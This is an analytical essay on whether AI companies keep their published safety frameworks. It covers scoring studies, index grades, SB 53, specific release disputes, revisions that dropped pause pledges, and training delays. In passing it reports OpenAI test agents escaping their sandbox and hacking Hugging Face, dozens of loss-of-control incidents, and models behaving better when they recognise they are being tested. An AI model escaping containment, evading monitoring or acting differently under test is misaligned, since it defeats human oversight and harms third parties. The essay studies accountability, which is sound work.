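The median framework scored 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, and aviation has had decades to develop its methods, so a fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already put in writing. For each criterion, the researchers took the best score that any company achieved, and then averaged those scores. A company that adopted all of its competitors' best provisions would score 54 percent, three times the median.

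A company that combined the best provisions from every company can outscore even the top one. Suppose one company scores 60 on auditing and 20 on setting risk thresholds, while another scores 20 and 60. Both average 40, but a company that borrowed the better provision from each would average 60.

The largest gap is in governance, or who makes decisions and who checks them. The best governance provisions would together score 75 percent, while the median score is 20 percent. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a risk executive, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. Companies could adopt these provisions without solving any open research problems, and they can read each other's frameworks online. If companies imitate each other as much as theories of organisations suggest, they seem to have copied the section headings more than the provisions under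 them. Nine of the 12 frameworks list two to four areas of risk to monitor, typically including cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, but most don't explain why those areas were chosen.

Much of the difference between frameworks comes from how firmly companies worded them. Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which let a company do nothing without breaking its commitment. This is partly why Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind, whose framework contains more hedged wording. But AI Lab Watch, a ranking website that rates companies' conduct more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

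Even a firm written commitment does not establish good safety practice. The researchers recorded whether a framework describes a process, but could not tell whether the process was any good. A company could set a clear threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it. The researchers point out that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on the model, although the company's framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A framework can also make a company look less careful than it is. California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might recommend vague wording even to a company that tests thoroughly. In addition, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

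The two columns in the table are still similar for the eight companies that appear in both. Their rank correlation is 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated rankings, and −1 means reversed rankings. The studies were done by different researchers, who used different criteria and mostly different documents. Differences in who signed can't explain the similarity, because all eight companies had signed both sets of commitments. Some companies are either consistently more careful than others or consistently better at writing about safety, and we can't tell which from either study.

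### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of what companies do. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and some came from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged these into a grade for each domain, then averaged the domain grades into an overall score. Anthropic had the highest score, 2.66 (a C+), and Mistral scored 0.33.

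Three of the six domains are useful for comparing promises with practice:

- Safety Frameworks covers the published text, much as SaferAI's study does.
- Risk Assessment covers the tests that companies have run on their current flagship models, including tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders before release. The experts were supposed to ignore promises here.
- Current Harms is the closest to outcomes. It includes models' results on safety benchmarks, users' privacy, military work, and how companies responded to serious incidents.

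The overall grade would be a poor choice for this purpose because it already includes the signatures. Three of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain cover whether a company reported under the G7 code, signed the EU code, and signed the Seoul commitments. A company with more signatures could get a better overall grade for that reason alone.

| Company | G7 report | EU code | Seoul | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
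|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | C− | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | No | No | Yes | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | D− | F | C− |
| xAI | No | Safety chapter only | Yes | D | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | F | F | F |

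A single signature may be a poor guide to a company's safety practice. The seven companies marked as signatories in the Seoul column have Risk Assessment grades ranging from C+ to F. Both non-signatories got an F, but so did two of the signatories. Alibaba Cloud, which signed none of the commitments, did better on Current Harms than three companies that had signed at least one.

### Do signatures go with better grades?

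The institute did not test whether companies with more signatures got better grades, but we can do so from the table. We gave companies one point for each commitment, including xAI's partial signature of the EU code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have three points, xAI and Mistral two, Meta and Z.ai one, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek none.

The next step is to rank the companies from 1 (lowest) to 9 (highest), once by signatures and once by grade. Companies that tie share the average of their places. The three leaders occupy places 7, 8 and 9 for signatures, for example, so each gets a rank of 8. If x is a company's rank for signatures and y its rank for a grade, the average rank is 5 in both cases, and the rank correlation is:

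r = Σ(x − 5)(y − 5) ÷ √[Σ(x − 5)² × Σ(y − 5)²]

For signatures and Risk Assessment, this comes to 45.5 ÷ √(56.5 × 53), or 0.83. The second column of results below shows the same calculation with the three leaders removed and the other six companies re-ranked.

| What we compare | All nine companies | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and Risk Assessment | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Signatures and Current Harms | 0.50 | −0.75 |
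| Safety Frameworks grade and Risk Assessment | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Safety Frameworks grade and Current Harms | 0.74 | 0.06 |

Across all nine companies, those that signed more commitments seem to assess risk more thoroughly, but this pattern comes mostly from the three leaders, which signed everything and got the best Risk Assessment grades. Among the other six, the correlation is only 0.35, which chance could easily explain. If we shuffled their grades at random, a third of the possible arrangements would give a correlation at least that high.

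Leaving out the leaders can weaken the correlation, as often happens when we remove the companies at one end of a scale. But customers and regulators can easily learn that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have substantial safety teams without checking what they signed. Signatures would be more useful if they helped distinguish between the companies that outsiders know less about, and they don't seem to do that among those six.

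When we leave out the leaders, the companies with more signatures got worse grades for Current Harms. xAI and Mistral had two points each and both got an F, while Alibaba Cloud had none and got a C−. These grades don't show that signing makes companies careless, because one in ten random arrangements of the six grades would give a negative correlation at least as strong, and the two Fs have more specific explanations. The experts marked xAI down for the sexualised images that Grok produced, and Mistral did badly on safety benchmarks.

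National law may also have played a part. Only one of the three Chinese companies had signed, but China requires chatbots to be tested before launch, which could help all three do better on benchmarks that measure harmful answers. Those tests evidently don't lead companies to publish much about severe risks, since all three got an F for Risk Assessment.

Counting xAI's partial signature as no signature changes the results somewhat, but not the general pattern. The correlation with Risk Assessment falls to 0.80 for all nine companies and 0.22 for the lower six, and the negative correlation with Current Harms weakens to −0.58.

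### Why a detailed framework may be more informative

Grades for Risk Assessment are much more closely related to grades for Safety Frameworks than to the number of signatures, and the relationship remains when we exclude the leading companies. This may be because a detailed framework is harder to produce without doing some of the work. An executive can sign a commitment in an afternoon, but to write down which test result would delay a release, someone at the company has to know which tests exist and what their results look like.

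A specific threshold also gives an employee who objects to a launch a stronger basis for the objection than a general promise does. It is equally possible that the text has no effect and companies that already test their models have more to write about.

The correlation of 0.87 among the lower six companies owes less to detail than it appears to, because only two of the six, Meta and xAI, have published a framework, and only those two avoided an F for Risk Assessment. Across all nine companies, the five with a published framework got a D− or better, and the four without one got an F. Companies that kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework therefore got better grades, but this doesn't show whether a better framework goes with better testing.

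All five companies with frameworks signed the Seoul commitments, so they can't be told apart by whether they signed, but SaferAI scored each company's framework separately. The rank correlation between SaferAI's scores and the institute's grades is 0.67 for Risk Assessment and 0.82 for Current Harms. SaferAI scored frameworks from before February 2026, so its scores came earlier than the grades they appear to predict. These results are encouraging, but with only five companies, three in every 20 random arrangements of the Risk Assessment grades would match SaferAI's ranking at least as well.

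Companies also revise their frameworks. By the time of the July index, four of these five companies had weakened their pledges to pause, so a company's score for an old framework may not apply to its current one.

Among the lower six companies, the correlation between the framework grade and the Current Harms grade is almost zero. Frameworks deal mainly with severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, while the Current Harms grade covers matters such as privacy and watermarking.

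### Problems with the grades

Nine companies are too few to settle whether those that made the same commitments act alike. Only two of the lower six signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments, so one scandal at xAI or one good benchmark result at Mistral could change the answer.

The grades also aren't independent. The same panel of experts graded the same nine companies across several domains, and an expert who admires a company's framework may grade its test results more generously. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. The institute also reports that companies without a framework got credit in that domain for signing relevant commitments, so signatures directly affected the framework grades. One expert dismissed those commitments as generic.

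A bigger problem is that most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that reveals little about them, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. In the Risk Assessment domain, it found that the lowest-ranked companies offered "little to no substance to assess". An F could therefore mean that a company ran no tests or that it didn't publish the results. A company that publishes a lot will tend to have both a detailed framework and detailed test reports, so the two grades would correlate strongly even if every company tested equally well.

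The choice of experts may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks, and that several members of the panel share its concerns. Such experts might favour companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe, as Anthropic's do, over companies such as Mistral, whose leaders have played it down. That could change the ranking, whereas strictness alone would only lower everyone's grades.

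Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This complaint is reasonable for some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. It is a less convincing explanation for Mistral's last place. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, yet both got a C− for Current Harms, and a company that releases open-weight models can still publish a safety framework.

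### Testing the models directly

Researchers can test how models behave instead of relying on what companies disclose. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on one attempt to test AI agents this way, in which leading models differed greatly and open-weight models had the worst results.

The result for open-weight models could support either side of Mistral's dispute with the index. Developers of these models may take less care over safety, or testing the model alone may miss controls that customers would add.

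Tests of models are also hard to match with commitments, because companies sign the commitments and write the frameworks, and one company may sell several models. A company might apply its strictest procedures only to its most capable models and sell a cheaper one that few people have examined as closely. A customer therefore can't assume that all of a signatory's models behave alike.

A good result on a staged task doesn't show that the developer tested the model for severe risks before releasing it. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. But a company can't improve its result by publishing a longer document, and outsiders can test a model whether or not its developer has signed anything or answers surveys. They can also repeat the same tests on each new generation of models to measure whether the signatories' models are becoming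 more alike.

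## Do AI companies keep the safety rules they wrote themselves?

A safety framework is easier to check than a general principle because the company has written down what it will do. Critics have used these frameworks to accuse OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic of failing to meet their own commitments. OpenAI, Google and xAI mostly replied that the rule in question didn't apply, and Anthropic had changed its rule.

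### How a promise became a legal duty

Companies that made the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised governments to publish and follow safety frameworks, but no one could penalise a company that didn't. Lawmakers have since built on these frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

| | What a company has to do | Who can act on a breach | Largest penalty |
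|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish a framework and keep to it | Nobody | None |
| EU code of practice, if the company signs | Follow a framework that it sends to the AI Office | The AI Office, under the AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |

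The Californian penalty is small for a large developer. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the three months to June 2026 (Liu, 2026, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes. If the whole year matched the first half, the largest EU fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, would be roughly $740 million, hundreds of times the largest Californian penalty for a single violation.

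### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has written two safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework, from 2023, is the company's own policy on severe risks. OpenAI presents the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code.

The newer document covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI defines tiers from 1 to 3 for every category except harmful manipulation, which has none because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control, for example, if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detecting misbehaviour.

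In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, after publishing the new framework, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning tiers to any of them. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework instead. According to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

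OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The reply doesn't explain why the tiers are missing. It also treats the newer framework as a description of OpenAI's practices, but SB 53 makes it a set of rules the company must follow.

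The allegation is stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity because the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This closely matches the definition of Tier 3 for cyber offence, so readers can infer the tier. There was no tier to assign for manipulation. Loss of control is the more serious omission, because OpenAI had defined tiers for it and the older framework seems to offer no substitute.

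In its defence, OpenAI could point out that it agreed to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and did not expressly promise to publish them. It may also have recorded the tiers in its reports to the EU's AI Office, which the public can't read. But SB 53 separately requires companies to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and a California Assembly analysis of the bill includes models that evade control in its definition of catastrophic risk.

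To decide whether this is decoupling, an investigator would need to know what OpenAI's staff did before each release.

| What happened inside OpenAI | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Staff assigned a loss-of-control tier before the release but didn't publish it | OpenAI followed its process, and the dispute is about disclosure |
| Nobody assigned a tier | Policy-practice decoupling |
| Staff assigned a tier after executives had decided to release the model | Symbolic compliance |
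| Staff assigned a tier in time, and a higher one would have delayed the release or added safeguards | Substantive compliance |

Dated internal records could distinguish the first three cases. The last case is harder to establish because a tier doesn't commit OpenAI to anything specific. Forlini reports that the company promised different safeguards for each tier, but the framework doesn't list any. OpenAI promises to use "appropriate" safeguards and not to deploy a model while its remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which the company judges for itself.

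### Disputes about whether a rule applied

Gallagher describes three earlier disputes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The account draws on the Midas Project's own monitoring, so it presents the critics' side.

| Release | The company's rule | The objection | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | Don't deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | It scored 71.9% | The model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply |
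| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | A "High" cybersecurity rating requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself | OpenAI released it without all of those safeguards | They are needed only if the model can also work independently for long periods |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | Evaluate again after a "material increase in performance" | It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google published no new evaluation | The existing evaluation applied; Google later added that it had run further tests |

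The case against xAI is the simplest, because the company had set a numerical limit and its model exceeded it. Gallagher adds that coding models may pose a greater risk of loss of control because they often act as agents, which makes exempting them hard to justify. Google may have run all the necessary tests, but outsiders had to rely on its word.

The OpenAI dispute was over how to read a sentence OpenAI had written. The company called the wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026) and said that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its full testing process without showing that it could work independently for long periods. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. Gallagher also points out that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, the ability that its explanation depends on.

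In contract disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to be clear. No independent body interprets safety frameworks this way before a model goes on sale, so a company that writes an unclear rule can release the model under the interpretation it prefers and argue about the wording later.

### California's case against OpenAI

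In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, left protections off experimental models, and kept testing them despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out.

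No court has ruled on these claims, though OpenAI has acknowledged some of the facts behind them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) notes the company's report in August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two totals might use different definitions or come from different dates, but if they are comparable, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents to the public.

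Evidence from outside the lawsuit includes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) lists the steps he described, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards, and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions. All of these steps came after the attack, but the suit is largely about what OpenAI said and did before it.

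Other plaintiffs agree that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Four campaign groups set out a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

California's complaint cites two general laws on its title page, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations would match one maximum penalty under SB 53. The other remedies are probably a bigger threat to OpenAI. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to stop the practices and make OpenAI restore money that people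 lost because of them, and the state also wants any profits from the alleged violations.

OpenAI's framework may have been a poor basis for the case. The company applies the framework's risk assessments to released models, and to internal models only in some cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. A developer can therefore have a serious safety failure that the rules it wrote for SB 53 largely don't cover.

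OpenAI lists one security measure in the framework that bears on the attack: "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means that models run in isolation with limited connections to the outside. If OpenAI did this properly and the agents escaped anyway, the failure was means-ends decoupling. If staff disregarded warnings that company policy told them to act on, it was policy-practice decoupling. Bonta alleges both a weak test environment and a failure to follow internal policies. The lawsuit could help settle the question, because a court can order a company to produce internal records that researchers almost never see.

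### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by rewriting it. Suppose a framework requires a pause in five situations, all five occur, and the company pauses in only one. It has followed its rule 20 percent of the time. If it had first deleted the requirement for the other four situations, the same conduct would count as full compliance.

The most prominent example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. It tied safety measures to a model's capabilities and committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the necessary measures in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a third version without that commitment.

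Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports, and reviews by outsiders. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It had hoped that the industry would agree on the risks, but this hadn't happened. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This argument is somewhat persuasive if rivals are close behind and wouldn't slow down in response. But it applies to almost any safety measure that puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, so a company that relied on it consistently would promise very little.

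Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave a less familiar reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". When a test result can force a company to stop work, everyone involved has a reason to hope the test finds nothing. Loosening a strict rule could therefore make the testing more honest. Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

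Other leading developers have moved in the same direction. According to Axios, experts found in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". OpenAI said in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

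It is debatable whether such a revision breaks a promise. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it does, but companies had always reserved the right to update their frameworks. The Seoul commitments do little to settle this because signatories set their own risk thresholds, so a company can keep its promise to stay below its thresholds by raising them.

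SB 53 also allows developers to weaken their frameworks. A developer that makes an important change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law may not even cover the change at Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

### Two delays that cost something

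OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026, somewhat to their own disadvantage. These delays are better evidence of a company's priorities than a written policy is, but they are evidence of whether a company follows its policy only if the policy required the delay.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cybersecurity level in the Preparedness Framework. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, while smaller runs continued.

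The written policy partly explains this. A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development, as OpenAI said when it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September. But OpenAI acted in August, when it had only preliminary evidence that the rule applied. The rule also seems to have required safeguards rather than a pause, so a company with good enough safeguards could have kept training. The attack would have been a good reason to stop even without the framework.

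The pause did not delay Astra for long, since OpenAI released it on 3 September. Liu reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had expected the delay to affect later models instead. The extra monitoring that OpenAI introduced may have a more lasting effect. OpenAI estimated that it would add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to a written rule. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He adds that the company acted "proactively" and not because of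 an incident. Anthropic therefore seems to have set the standard at around the same time as it delayed training, so the delay was probably a new decision rather than the result of an existing threshold.

Amodei also notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay erases almost half the lead. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work.

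Anthropic paused nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. In this case, someone who relied on the text alone would have wrongly expected the company to become less willing to delay. The pause also suggests that the company's argument about competition was mainly an argument against binding itself in advance, since it accepted a short delay while its rivals carried on.

Outsiders can't easily verify either delay. Liu says online critics wondered whether OpenAI was using safety to explain a disappointing training run. Both companies were also calling for a coordinated slowdown, and delaying their own work made that call more credible. A delay would still set a company back under either motive, but a company that pauses at its own discretion can resume whenever it chooses. Commenting on earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed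 "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. A written rule could provide this, but only if the company couldn't rewrite it when it became inconvenient.

### Does legal force make promises vaguer?

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Gallagher thinks this happened at Anthropic, where the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed promises are in the voluntary policy.

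OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar weakness. All three sentences in its section on outside experts describe what OpenAI "may" do. The framework does commit the company to reassessing it at least once every 12 months and to publishing important changes, with reasons, within 30 days, but SB 53 requires both. OpenAI seems to have made firm commitments only where the law required them.

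This evidence comes from two companies, and safety frameworks contained vague wording before SB 53 became law. SaferAI's researchers found plenty of it in frameworks that were voluntary when most of the companies wrote them. To blame SB 53, we would have to show that the same companies would have written firmer rules without it.

Fear of the fine is also a weak explanation for why companies water down whatever becomes binding. Gallagher argues that they do this, but also that a $1 million penalty does little to deter them. A penalty too small to make OpenAI keep a promise is probably also too small to stop it from making one. Companies may worry more about the consequences of being found to have broken the law, such as private lawsuits, nervous investors and stricter legislation. California's suit could make them similarly cautious about what they say elsewhere, because it treats reassuring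 public statements as possible deception. A company could reduce that risk by testing more carefully or by saying less.

Legal requirements have probably led OpenAI to make broader promises. Its Frontier Governance Framework names the same four categories of risk as the EU code, while its older Preparedness Framework appears to leave out two of them. Feedbagel's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* mentions critics' complaint that OpenAI dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The law led OpenAI to include manipulation in the newer framework, although without tiers.

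SB 53 also gave the Midas Project a specific violation to accuse OpenAI of. Before 2026, a watchdog that noticed a missing assessment could only complain that the company had broken its word. Now it can ask the attorney general to investigate. The law also requires companies to report incidents that their frameworks failed to prevent. They generally have 15 days to tell the state about a loss of control that causes injury or damage, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Fortune, 2026).

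In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had just slowed its own training and would gain if its rivals faced stricter rules, so the request is consistent with both self-interest and concern about safety.

Improvement in practice is much harder to find. In each dispute over its 2026 models, OpenAI released the model first and argued about compliance afterwards. The two delays in training had other explanations. SB 53 may have prompted tests or prevented releases that nobody outside the companies knows about, but the public record so far shows more change in the companies' documents than in their model releases.

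The policy writer Dean Ball says the law's choice to leave the content of the rules open is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for officials to know the right standards. Gallagher accepts that officials shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think the regulated companies should either. She points to American accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards, a federal agency oversees the board, and companies hire auditors to check their accounts against the standards.

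### The White House accord

The next test of voluntary promises is an agreement signed in Washington on 29 September 2026. Duball reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

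All six companies made the same promise, so we can't compare them with similar companies that refused. But outsiders may be able to see which of the six hire an auditor and set up a board committee, as they could see which companies published a framework after the Seoul summit.

Hiring an auditor matters less than what the auditor may examine and what happens after a bad report. Gallagher suggests that an auditor who only checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to pass. The same would be true of any company with easy rules. Duball describes the accord's requirements for outside assessment as broad, so audits this easy could satisfy them.

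## How can real compliance be told apart from symbolic compliance?

An audit can show that a company followed its rules, but not that the rules changed its decisions. To show a change, we need evidence of what the company did and some idea of what it would have done without the rules.

### Signs that a rule affects decisions

Budget and staff are the easiest signs to look for, because a company that spends nothing on a promise is probably not keeping it. But a developer can inflate these figures by moving its content moderators into a "safety" department, or by counting research that mainly makes its models easier to sell. Headcounts also don't show whether staff have authority, and most of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed lacked it. Headcounts should also be compared with workload, since a company that doubles its safety staff but releases four times as many models has half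 as many safety staff per release.

The power to stop a release is a more direct sign of real compliance. An investigator would ask who can block a launch, whether that person answers to the executive in charge of the product, and who can overrule them. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. A company could fake compliance by giving the veto to someone whose bonus depends on the launch. Counting vetoes can also mislead, because a reviewer who has never blocked a release may have no real power, or product teams may fix problems early because they expect the reviewer to object.

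Real compliance is easier to recognise when following a rule would cost a company money, as when OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training. But a company can give a safety reason for a delay it needed anyway, so an investigator should check whether staff recorded the safety concern before any commercial problem appeared. Conflicts between rules and profit are rare, and a company with undemanding rules may never face one. Companies are also more likely to publicise the conflicts they handled well.

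Investigators can also look at how a company responds when someone discovers a breach, including how soon it tells the regulator and whether the same failure happens again. But a company could look honest by confessing to minor breaches while hiding serious ones. Looking only at discovered breaches also misses the rest, and it can make careful companies look worse because they find more, as Fariss argued about human rights monitors. Near misses would give investigators more cases to study. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a set of governance indicators, includes an indicator for whether reporting rules cover near misses. It also separates making a safety commitment from disclosing what happened afterwards, but the evidence it lists for disclosure is progress reports, which signatories may well write themselves.

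The last sign is whether a company's reports match what an outside inspector finds. Suppose a company reports that it ran every promised test on all of its 20 releases, but an inspector finds complete records for only 14. The gap would be a reason to doubt the company's other reports as well. But the company could narrow the gap by choosing a friendly inspector or tidying the files it expects the inspector to read. And if the inspector accepts the same weak test as the company, their findings can match even though the test doesn't make anyone safer.

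A company could fake any one of these signs fairly easily. Faking all five for years would be much harder, because many employees would have to take part and some would eventually leave and talk about it.

### What silence means under New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that compliance with even a simple rule is hard to measure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote have had to get a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results, and notify candidates.

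The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it recommends 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing its ratio, however low.

*Null Compliance* (2024) had 155 students look for employers' audits and notices as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices across 391 employers. Only 11 employers had published both.

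The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for instance because the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other criterion. So two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided. It therefore doesn't follow that about 95 percent of the employers broke the law.

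The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding no audit from an employer. The employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have received a bad audit and hidden it. They call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. The compliance rate could be anywhere from 5 percent, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100 percent, if it covered only the 18 that published the required audit. Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected every public report they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits, but nobody knows how many there should have been.

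The employers' own explanations help only a little. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply. The law had changed that employer's behaviour, but anyone searching for an audit would have found none, just as with an employer that ignored the law.

The published audits probably make the tools look fairer than they are. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools score lower. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. The researchers point out that such a case can cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which they put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500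 a year.

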